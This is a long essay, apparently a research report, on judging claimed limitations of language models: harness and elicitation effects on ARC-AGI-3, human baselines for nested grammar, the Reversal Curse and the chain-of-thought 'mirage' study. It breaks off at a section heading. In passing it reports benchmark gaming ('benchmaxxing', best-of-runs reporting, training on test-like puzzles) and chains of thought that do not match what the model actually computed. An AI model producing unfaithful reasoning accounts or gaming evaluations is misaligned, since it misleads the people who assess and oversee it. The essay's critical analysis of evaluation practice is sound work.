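The prompt told models that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, but not that fewer moves would earn a higher score. Adding that would clarify the task without making the hard part easier. But telling the model what each key does would give away part of the answer, because working that out is part of the test.

Worked examples may show only what kind of answer the researcher wants, or they may give away the method or even the answer. In the Modus Tollens task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the right answer was always "Yes", so any example from that task would have hinted at the answer to every other question. A researcher can avoid this by taking examples from a different task with the same answer format.

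Millière and Rathkopf compare limiting a model's computation to asking a student to solve a maths problem in her head. She fails, but succeeds at once with pen and paper. A chain of thought helps in the same way if the model works out the steps itself. If the prompt lays out the steps, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment, the model only carries out the researcher's plan.

Longer thinking gives a model no new information about the problem, so if the model then succeeds, it probably already had the ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal computation many times before it answers. One question asked what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, with nothing else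 changed. But Gema and colleagues found that longer thinking can also lower accuracy, so it's worth trying several thinking budgets, not only the largest.

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to succeed by luck. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right the first time, but a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. In the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game, random moves win one time in 355, so a random player has about a 50% chance of winning at least once in 250 attempts.

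It also matters who picks out the successful attempt. If a program can check the answers, a user could run it too. If the researcher picks the one right answer out of ten, they have done part of the task for the model.

A tool reveals a model's ability if it takes over work that the test isn't about, but supplies the ability if it does the work being tested. People often disagree about which a tool has done.

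Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model and can teach it something new. A few examples showing the answer format probably won't do this, but thousands of solved problems of the tested kind may. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like those in the foundation's earlier tests, then train it on the solutions until almost every puzzle was familiar. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose, because Gemini 3 used the colour code from those tests (3 for green, for example) although the prompt didn't contain it. That is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but not that anyone had generated millions of them.

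The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. It needs no language model, so the help clearly supplies the ability. In less obvious cases, testers can give the same help to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does as well, the help accounts for most of the success.

Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, scored 96.4% on the public games by using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The result shows that Gemini can follow a manual, but it is little evidence of whether Gemini could have worked out the games alone.

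### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the web and uses for official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

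The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 past grids.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score. It also published a result only for both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its harness as a standard set-up that keeps comparisons fair.

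In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
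|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as it did at low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that work in private and then lose it. This is only a guess, but comparing the notes in the two sets of runs could test it.

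In the first row, reasoning was switched off, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the history.

### Which score answers which question?

OpenAI's launch publicity used the 99.9% score, and many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%. The technology site The Next Web objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that these scores came from different harnesses and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That criticism is right, but the article's title goes too far. Sol had similar settings in OpenAI's own experiment and scored only 38.3%, so the harness alone can't explain the 99.9%.

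Sol's 38.3% was on the public games, which complicates the comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize later described them in its testing policy as harder than the semi-private set. Sol did better on the public games with the official harness. Either way, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

Which score to use depends on the claim being tested. The 99.9% score is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can't learn unfamiliar games of this kind without instructions. It is also the better guide for developers who will use the same settings. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW points out that any developer can switch on the features it uses. Both could be true, because customers can use those features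 with OpenAI's models but rival companies can't use them with their own.

The Standard score is more useful for comparing models, or for measuring how well a model keeps its own notes. Comparisons also require matching settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model, which was tested only at high effort because the testing window was short. Astra's 54.8% at high effort is therefore a fairer comparison than its 62.7%, although "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking at both companies.

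Neither score settles whether Astra has general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

It is harder to decide how much help the main leaderboard should allow. According to the blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built to solve the test but accepts general settings that are open to every user. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this position with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on the game BP35.

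The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its example only partly supports this, because neither of the two games was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness worked on one of them and failed on the other. As the foundation points out, the 97.1% also shows that a score of 0% didn't mean the model was unable to read the grid or send moves.

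The line between model and harness also changes over time. Chains of thought began as a way of prompting a model from outside, and developers later built them into reasoning models, so a test "without help" in 2026 includes something that counted as help in 2022. The foundation expects the best general ideas to end up inside the models in the same way.

### Do tools show reasoning or replace it?

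The Apple team behind the puzzle study argues that tools raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, and compares using them to using software in a maths exam. Critics reply that a model which writes a correct program must have understood the problem.

Software spoils an exam only if it does what the exam is meant to test. A calculator spoils a test of mental arithmetic, but not most physics exams. To support its argument, the Apple team therefore has to state which steps count as reasoning and show that the tool carried out those steps. The argument meets both conditions for Tower of Hanoi if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out the moves, because the computer then does that part.

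The critics need to show that the model wasn't just reproducing a memorised program, as it may have done for Tower of Hanoi. For that, they need a problem whose rules the model has to discover, and a program that also works on cases the model hadn't seen when writing it.

Another ARC Prize experiment comes closer to this. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nobody had given Astra the rules, so unless it had seen the game in training, the programs contain rules it worked out itself. That is much better evidence of understanding than a program for Tower of Hanoi.

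The scoring also helps here because it counts only moves made in the game. A program can search through millions of possible plans without using any of its allowance of moves, but only once the model has learned the rules well enough to simulate the game. Trying moves blindly in the game itself soon uses up the allowance.

It is still unclear how to divide the credit between a model and its tools. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of both. Giving several models the same tools would test this more directly. If a weak model then matched Astra, most of the credit would belong to the tools. If it still failed, Astra must have contributed something that the tools didn't.

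### How far can the set-up move a score?

Gringras and Salahshoor summarise earlier work by three organisations that test advanced models. Apollo Research observed that models that fail without examples, tools or supporting software often succeed with a better set-up. METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more than the model version on certain tasks where a model acts over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute interprets each result only as part of a longer trend across models and set-ups.

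The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that METR's finding isn't a general rule. With the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, while giving Astra the adapter added 37. The set-up mattered more for Sol on the public games, where it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Bedi reports 96.2% for a run without manuals from earlier runs. This figure may partly reflect the work of engineers at Bedi's company, which makes software for AI agents, because they could study the public games in advance.

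Small losses can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, independently of one another, it keeps only 63% (0.95⁹). In their more detailed example, a badly set-up model achieves about 12% of the best performance on a coding test. But four of the factors in that example also involve a change of model, so the 12% doesn't measure the effect of the set-up alone.

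### When to stop helping

Without a stopping rule, supporters of a model can keep adding help until it succeeds, and critics can stop at the first failure. TNW quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the published version listed it as 99.99%.

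The draft figure matches Astra's result at maximum effort, and the published one is close to its result at high effort. OpenAI may have switched to the best of the six runs. Picking the best run makes little difference when all six are near 100%, but on a test of 100 questions with a true score of 50%, the best of six independent runs would be about six points too high on average. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation: settings and grading are often still changing just before a launch. He suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

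A better rule is to set the amount of help before the test and publish it. Researchers would state the prompts, thinking budget, number of attempts, tools, any extra training and the most they will spend. They can refine all of this on practice problems, but should change nothing once they start on the test problems.

Testers also have to put equal effort into each condition they compare. If a team spends a week improving its prompt on the original questions and then uses the same prompt on altered ones, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the prompt having been tuned to the originals.

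Giving models "equal" help can mean giving each the same set-up or the same budget, and these can produce different results. The research firm SemiAnalysis chose something closer to the same budget for GDPx, its November 2026 test of long professional tasks. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, each model had eight hours per task and used its own developer's harness where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and Astra came third with 9.6%.

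SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters held both models back. Astra came first when SemiAnalysis left out the three areas where the filters applied. A blocked answer isn't evidence that a model is unable to do a task, so researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

A limit works only if testers keep to it. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all 12 of Astra's published runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Readers can at least see this, because ARC Prize published the costs.

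Researchers should also check that their set-up can bring out an ability the model is known to have. OpenAI was suspicious of Sol's low score partly because the model had already beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Someone could have used the official harness to test Sol on a simpler game that it was known to play well. If Sol had then played badly, the harness would have been the likely cause.

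If the set-up passes that check and the model still fails, a claim of inability is much more credible. The claim should still state the test's limits, for example "could not solve these puzzles in ten attempts of 64,000 tokens each, without tools". If the model later succeeds with more help, that would then show where the limitation ends, and the original result could still be correct.

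## What must a comparison with people hold equal?

Many claimed limitations are based on comparisons in which people succeed at a task and language models fail. The human result can be as misleading as the model's. If the people had more practice or clearer instructions than the model, that may explain why they scored higher.

### Verbs in nested sentences

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one clause inside another. A reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", even though other words separate each verb from its subject. Many linguists call such nesting recursion and see the ability to process it as a hallmark of human language.

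Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied Italian sentences in which one subject-verb pair sits inside another. They used a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Only a few of its 1,300 internal units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. In 20 such networks, switching off two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance on one type of sentence.

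The researchers predicted that a network with so little storage would keep the number of the outer subject and lose that of the inner one, and the results matched. When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet *hold*", so it did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The team also tested 61 Italian psychology students, who each read 540 sentences and reported any errors. The students did better than chance on the hardest inner verbs, but only marginally (p = 0.028).

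*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, in English. The largest model made almost no errors when the sentences lacked a phrase like "near the cabinet". With such a phrase added, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb in one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns. An example is "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", where the models preferred "hold". Millière notes that the much larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance there.

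The paper's human results come from the earlier study in Italian, despite its title, and the change of language matters. An English plural verb such as "hold" looks the same as several other verb forms ("to hold", "I hold"), so it appears in text far more often than the singular "holds". All the models tested in English made more errors with singular subjects, and GPT-2 did not fall below chance on the reverse pattern, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold". A general bias towards the more common form may explain part of the failure. English speakers also make more agreement errors when a plural noun comes between subject and verb, so they might struggle with the same sentences.

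### What the people had and the models lacked

In 2023, the researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the start of a sentence. He gave DeepMind's Chinchilla several example sentences before each test item. According to Millière, the model then did better than the students even in the hardest conditions.

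| | Italian students | GPT-2 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Report whether a sentence contains an error | Give the correct verb form a higher probability | Same as GPT-2 |
| Preparation | Instructions and 40 practice sentences per session | None | Several example sentences |
| Feedback | After every sentence | None | None |
| Result on the hardest inner verbs | Slightly above chance | Below chance | Better than the students |

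Chinchilla was also a much stronger model than GPT-2, so the examples may not fully explain its success. But size alone is unlikely to explain it either, because GPT-3 had more than twice as many parameters as Chinchilla and still failed. Giving GPT-2 the same examples would help to separate their effect from that of using a stronger model.

Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. Even after the practice session, the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures. Their advantage over GPT-2 may therefore have depended partly on what they learned during the experiment.

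### Are a few examples equivalent to practice?

The students still had more practice and feedback on the task than Chinchilla. They completed 80 practice sentences over two sessions and learned after each of the 540 test sentences whether they had answered correctly. Chinchilla was given a handful of correct sentences and no feedback.

The examples may serve the same purpose as the instructions. Nobody tells a language model that the task is to be grammatical, and people make mistakes in sentences like these, so the most likely next word isn't always the correct one. A few correct examples suggest that the text comes from a careful writer.

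If every example has the same structure, a model could also learn a shortcut from them, such as that the first verb agrees with the second noun, without working out which clause is which. The students could have learned this rule too, since their sentences followed a few fixed templates. Millière and Rathkopf report that models given examples also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than those the students saw. This is evidence against a simple shortcut if the examples had shallower nesting than the sentences the models were tested on.

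Correct examples of a different sentence type would show whether the model needs this shortcut. If it does, the next step would be to test whether people rely on it too.

A few sentences are far too little to teach a model English grammar, so Lampinen's result is good evidence that Chinchilla already had most of what the task required. It is weaker evidence that the model processes nested clauses as people do.

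### What counts as chance?

The models and the students also did different tasks. The models chose between two verb forms, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The students judged whole sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues counted an error whenever a student failed to notice a wrong verb.

Going by the paper's description, about two-thirds of the sentences contained some kind of mistake. A student who noticed this and guessed "incorrect" two-thirds of the time would miss only a third of the wrong verbs, without knowing any grammar. The students' narrow lead over chance could therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect". To rule this out, a reader would have to compare how often the students rejected sentences with wrong verbs to how often they rejected correct sentences, which the paper reports separately.

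Giving people and models the same task isn't simple either. When researchers asked GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical, its accuracy was low. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and colleagues reanalysed those sentences by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to them, and found that models did almost perfectly on most constructions. Critics replied that this was unfair to people, who have no comparable probabilities to measure. Millière accepts that the two measures differ but argues that probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to grammar.

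### Real people and idealised ones

Firestone, who applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines, calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side faces a superficial constraint that the other doesn't. Researchers can equalise the conditions by giving the model the preparation that people had or by removing it from the people. Lampinen gave the model examples that served as something like the students' preparation, and his reanalysis of the students' first attempts came closer to removing that preparation.

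Even when conditions are equal, a critic may score a model against an inflated idea of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias against nonhumans "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he argues that comparative bias affects the criticisms that neural networks need too much data, that specially altered inputs can fool them, and that nobody can interpret how they work. The last criticism, for example, sets networks apart from people only if people can accurately explain how they reach their own decisions.

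The same mistake is easy to make with recursion. A person who knows the rules of grammar can in theory put clauses inside clauses forever, but Lakretz and colleagues point out that most people find one level of nesting fairly hard and three levels nearly impossible. They suggest that the difference between the network and people may be one of degree, since the network can track one long-distance link between subject and verb, while people can manage two but would fail on three. Hu's reanalysis is consistent with this, because the models did poorly on only one construction, a clause nested in the middle of another, and people were near chance on it too.

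If people make the same errors as models, critics can't use those errors as evidence that models lack an ability people have. That doesn't make the models' errors acceptable. If a task requires perfect grammar, both people and models may fall short.

### When errors match and when they differ

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. Psychologists call the tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions belief bias. A model that accepts the argument has made a mistake, but to show that it reasons worse than people, a researcher has to give people the same problem.

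Similar scores don't mean that people and models make the same errors. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of a test right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa shows how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

kappa = (actual agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

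If they agree on 90% of the questions, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69, so they tend to find the same questions hard. If they agree on 68%, kappa is zero, and they have different weaknesses despite their equal scores.

When people and a model make the same errors, that is evidence against the claim that people have an ability the model lacks. It is weaker evidence that people and the model work the same way, because a model trained on human writing may pick up human mistakes, and some questions are hard for almost any method. Different errors suggest different methods, but don't by themselves show that either people or the model lack the ability.

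In the Italian study, both people and the network made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. A longer gap before the inner verb made the network significantly worse, but this effect was not significant in people. The researchers could also look inside the network to see why it failed, which is much better evidence of a limitation than its score alone. However, the network was recurrent, so this evidence doesn't automatically apply to GPT-2.

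### Who were the people?

"Human performance" can mean the average of a group, its best member or a panel of experts. The 61 students took part for course credit and made some errors even on easy sentences, probably from lapses of attention. Their average is a fair estimate of how such students do in a long experiment, but it understates what an attentive person can do.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complain that studies may not report how many people took part or how expert they were. Either can change the conclusion. If three of five experts solve a problem, the success rate among such experts could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%.

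*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires researchers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Researchers must also describe the testing conditions, including which resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. They should also report time limits and pay, since people who earn nothing for a right answer may not try hard.

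Developers don't yet report such tests consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but they covered many inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

Even a large sample may represent only one kind of person. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, objects that researchers often treat results from narrow, typically Western groups as universal. This matters more when testing how people sort objects into categories, which can vary between cultures, than when testing the rules of Italian grammar.

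### Advantages on the model's side

Mismatched conditions can favour models too. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second, with a quarter-second pause between words, and couldn't look back. This reasonably matched the recurrent network, which also processes one word at a time. But GPT-2 and Chinchilla are transformers, which can draw on any earlier word in the sentence. People who could reread the sentences would probably have done better, so Chinchilla's lead over the students doesn't show that it is better than people at nested grammar in general.

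Models also don't get tired, and the best ones have learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Lakretz and colleagues argue that their comparison was fair in the amount of language involved. Their network trained on about 80 million tokens, while children hear fewer than 30 million words in their first three years. But the students were 23 on average, and at the same rate they could have heard up to about 230 million words, so they may well have had more experience of language than the network.

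Whether the model and the person must have had equal exposure to language depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that models learn grammar as efficiently as children must match their exposure. This isn't necessary when asking only whether a model can now handle nested sentences, just as an examiner doesn't have to match two students' schooling before testing them.

Having seen similar questions before can also make a good score misleading. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns against assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful test of a fluent language model. A person who passes a medical exam can usually apply the knowledge to patients, but a model that has memorised similar questions may not be able to.

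### When no human baseline is needed

A researcher who claims only that a model fails a task doesn't have to test people if the task has an independent standard of success. For example, the same rules apply to a Tower of Hanoi solution whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers also don't need human scores to compare two models, or to decide whether a model makes too many errors for a particular job. People can still help check whether a question is ambiguous, as with the kiwi problem.

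STREAM allows tests without a human baseline, but asks developers to explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible and to give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. Millière and Rathkopf similarly regard human abilities as a good starting point when looking for abilities in models, but not as a condition models must meet.

A claim that mentions people, even indirectly, needs a human baseline. Saying that models fail at a basic skill usually implies that people have it, and the Italian students' early attempts at nested sentences suggest that this assumption is worth checking.

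## What can training experiments and proofs show about a failure to generalise?

To test whether a model generalises, researchers need to know what its training data contained. Outsiders usually can't find this out for commercial models. Some researchers therefore train their own models on data they have written, while others try to prove mathematically that a type of model will fail no matter how it is trained.

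### Facts that models learn in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model can't have learned these facts anywhere else. In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another group it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

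| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% correct | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% correct | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name. When the question reversed the order, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. This failure persisted with other training settings, Llama models and a much larger dataset. It also persisted after the team added celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, which was meant to teach the model that such facts can be reversed.

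"The Reversal Curse" also tested for the same effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. An answer counted as a success if GPT-4 got it right at least once in ten attempts.

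This second experiment is weaker evidence, and Berglund and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. They didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on, and text about famous people probably mentions their parents more often than text about the parents mentions their famous children. GPT-4 might also have avoided some questions because its developer had trained it to protect people's privacy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama models without such training showed the same kind of gap.

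The likely cause is the way these models learn. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a left-to-right model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The sentence about Daphne Barrington therefore raises

P(description | name)

but the reversed question depends on

P(name | description)

and nothing in the sentence trains the model to predict the name from the description.

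### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues noted that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on the dataset of invented celebrities or put the whole dataset in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and three wrong ones. The model got almost every reversed question right with the facts in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

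Guessing among four names would give 25%, so a score near zero needs another explanation. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, but the correct names had appeared only at the beginning. This preference could also hide some weak knowledge of the reversed facts. A fairer test would offer only names that had appeared in the same position.

When the facts are in its prompt, the model can look up the description and find the name next to it. Success in this condition shows that the model's failure when it had to rely on memory wasn't caused by an inability to get from "A is B" to "B is A". It doesn't show that the model could recall the fact from memory.

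Lampinen and colleagues also had a language model rephrase and reverse the training facts, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as it had with the facts in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues' rewordings had probably failed to help because they all kept the original order. Training on both directions no longer tests whether a model can generalise from one, but a developer can use a language model to supply the missing direction instead of writing it by hand.

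Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the key words with nonsense words. The model answered reversed questions correctly more often than chance. Other facts may have helped. For instance, a model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has a second way to conclude that eagles are birds.

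### What is the Reversal Curse a limit of?

Later work mostly treats the reversal curse as a limit in how training stores facts, not in a model's ability to reason with them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and greatly improved their results on reversed facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

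These remedies may not produce the kind of generalisation that people expect. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models that learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. The models could answer a reversed question only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity it asks for. Inside the networks, the two directions of a fact appeared to be stored separately, with little sign of a single representation that the model could use in both directions.

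The exception for facts in the prompt also has limits. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found that small GPT-2-style models can make reversal errors even when the prompt states the relationship. The narrower claim is therefore that left-to-right training on a fact in one order does little to help a model recall it in the other order, unless related facts give the model another way to do so.

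GPT-4's 33% accuracy is not a good guide to how current models perform. A reasoning model might identify a woman's celebrity child by thinking of likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother, which uses the direction it knows. If that worked, the model could answer the question even though the fact was still stored in only one direction.

### Is chain of thought a "mirage"?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled all the training data by training networks from scratch. The networks had from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The task used two operations on strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction F1 F2, a model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

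The team then tested the models on new tasks, new lengths and new formats. The table lists the kinds of new task, with examples from the paper's appendix. The team counted a response as correct only if both the step and the answer were right.

| Test | Example of training | Example of test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0.01% |
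| Partly new operations | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Entirely new operations | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, that is, on cases unlike those in the training data. But the last test is impossible to pass, because neither a model nor a person could know what F1 means without having seen it. The third test, as the paper defines it, has the same fault, although one of the paper's examples of it uses only operations that appeared in training.

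The second test is fairer, because the model had seen both operations. But in its training, F1 as a first step was always followed by F2, so a model that learned "after F1, do F2" would never have been wrong. The models seem to have learned something like this, since they got the intermediate step right every time and then applied the wrong operation. Even the 0.01% accuracy was a coincidence, because both operations give the same result for strings such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

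This is a real failure to generalise, but the training data had very little variety, since two operations allow only four combinations. A more informative test would use ten operations, train on 90 of the 100 combinations and test on the rest. The team also added a third operation, which reverses the string, and scores stayed below 10%, but those experiments still used only two operations at a time.

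The models quickly learned the new task after further training on about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch, but the models' speed may equally mean that they had already learned most of what they needed. If the percentage refers to all the four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples, far too few for the models to have memorised the answers for the rest.

Changes in length also reduced scores to zero. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of two, three, five and six letters, often because they added or dropped letters to reach the usual four. One model had learned to apply F1 twice. Asked to apply it once to AABD, it wrote a jumble that ended with the right answer, NNOQ, and then applied F1 again. It could apply F1 correctly but had also learned always to take two steps.

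In the format tests, the team inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they made more changes. Some of these tests are hard to interpret because the right answer isn't obvious when an unknown symbol appears in the middle of a string.

### Does the result carry over to large models?

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task and repeated the tests. Llama got 8.52% of new combinations right and Qwen got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both models scored 0% on one-step problems and close to 0% on three-step ones.

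This shows that narrow training can produce narrow behaviour in larger models too. But each model had trained on about three million examples, counting repeats, all from the same artificial task. The Reversal Curse experiments suggest also testing each model without this fine-tuning, with F1 and F2 explained in the prompt instead. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence about this kind of fine-tuning than about how a widely trained reasoning model uses its chain of thought.

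The press was less careful about this distinction. Ars Technica applied the conclusion to language models in general in a headline that Slashdot reproduced in *LLMs' 'Simulated Reasoning' Abilities Are a 'Brittle Mirage,' Researchers Find*.

The broader theory is also difficult to test on commercial models. If nobody knows what a model was trained on, a supporter can attribute every success to similar training data and every failure to unfamiliar questions. Testing the theory fairly requires a measure of how unfamiliar a question is, fixed before anyone sees the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that secret training data makes unfamiliarity hard to measure.

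Their paper also contains a theorem, which looks stronger than it is:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

B is the largest possible error on a question, and Δ runs from 0, when training and test questions have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. The theorem assumes that error has a maximum and that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. It puts an upper limit on the error but doesn't show that the error must grow. Once Δ reaches one half, that limit is at least B, which the error can't exceed anyway. Another theorem in the appendix already assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, and derives from this that success falls exponentially as tasks become less familiar.

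Models trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 always gave the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't matter, but they wrote the steps for the wrong order. This shows that the written steps can't always be trusted as an explanation, though they may still be useful. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), says that chains of thought improve results but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

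### Training on short problems and testing on long ones

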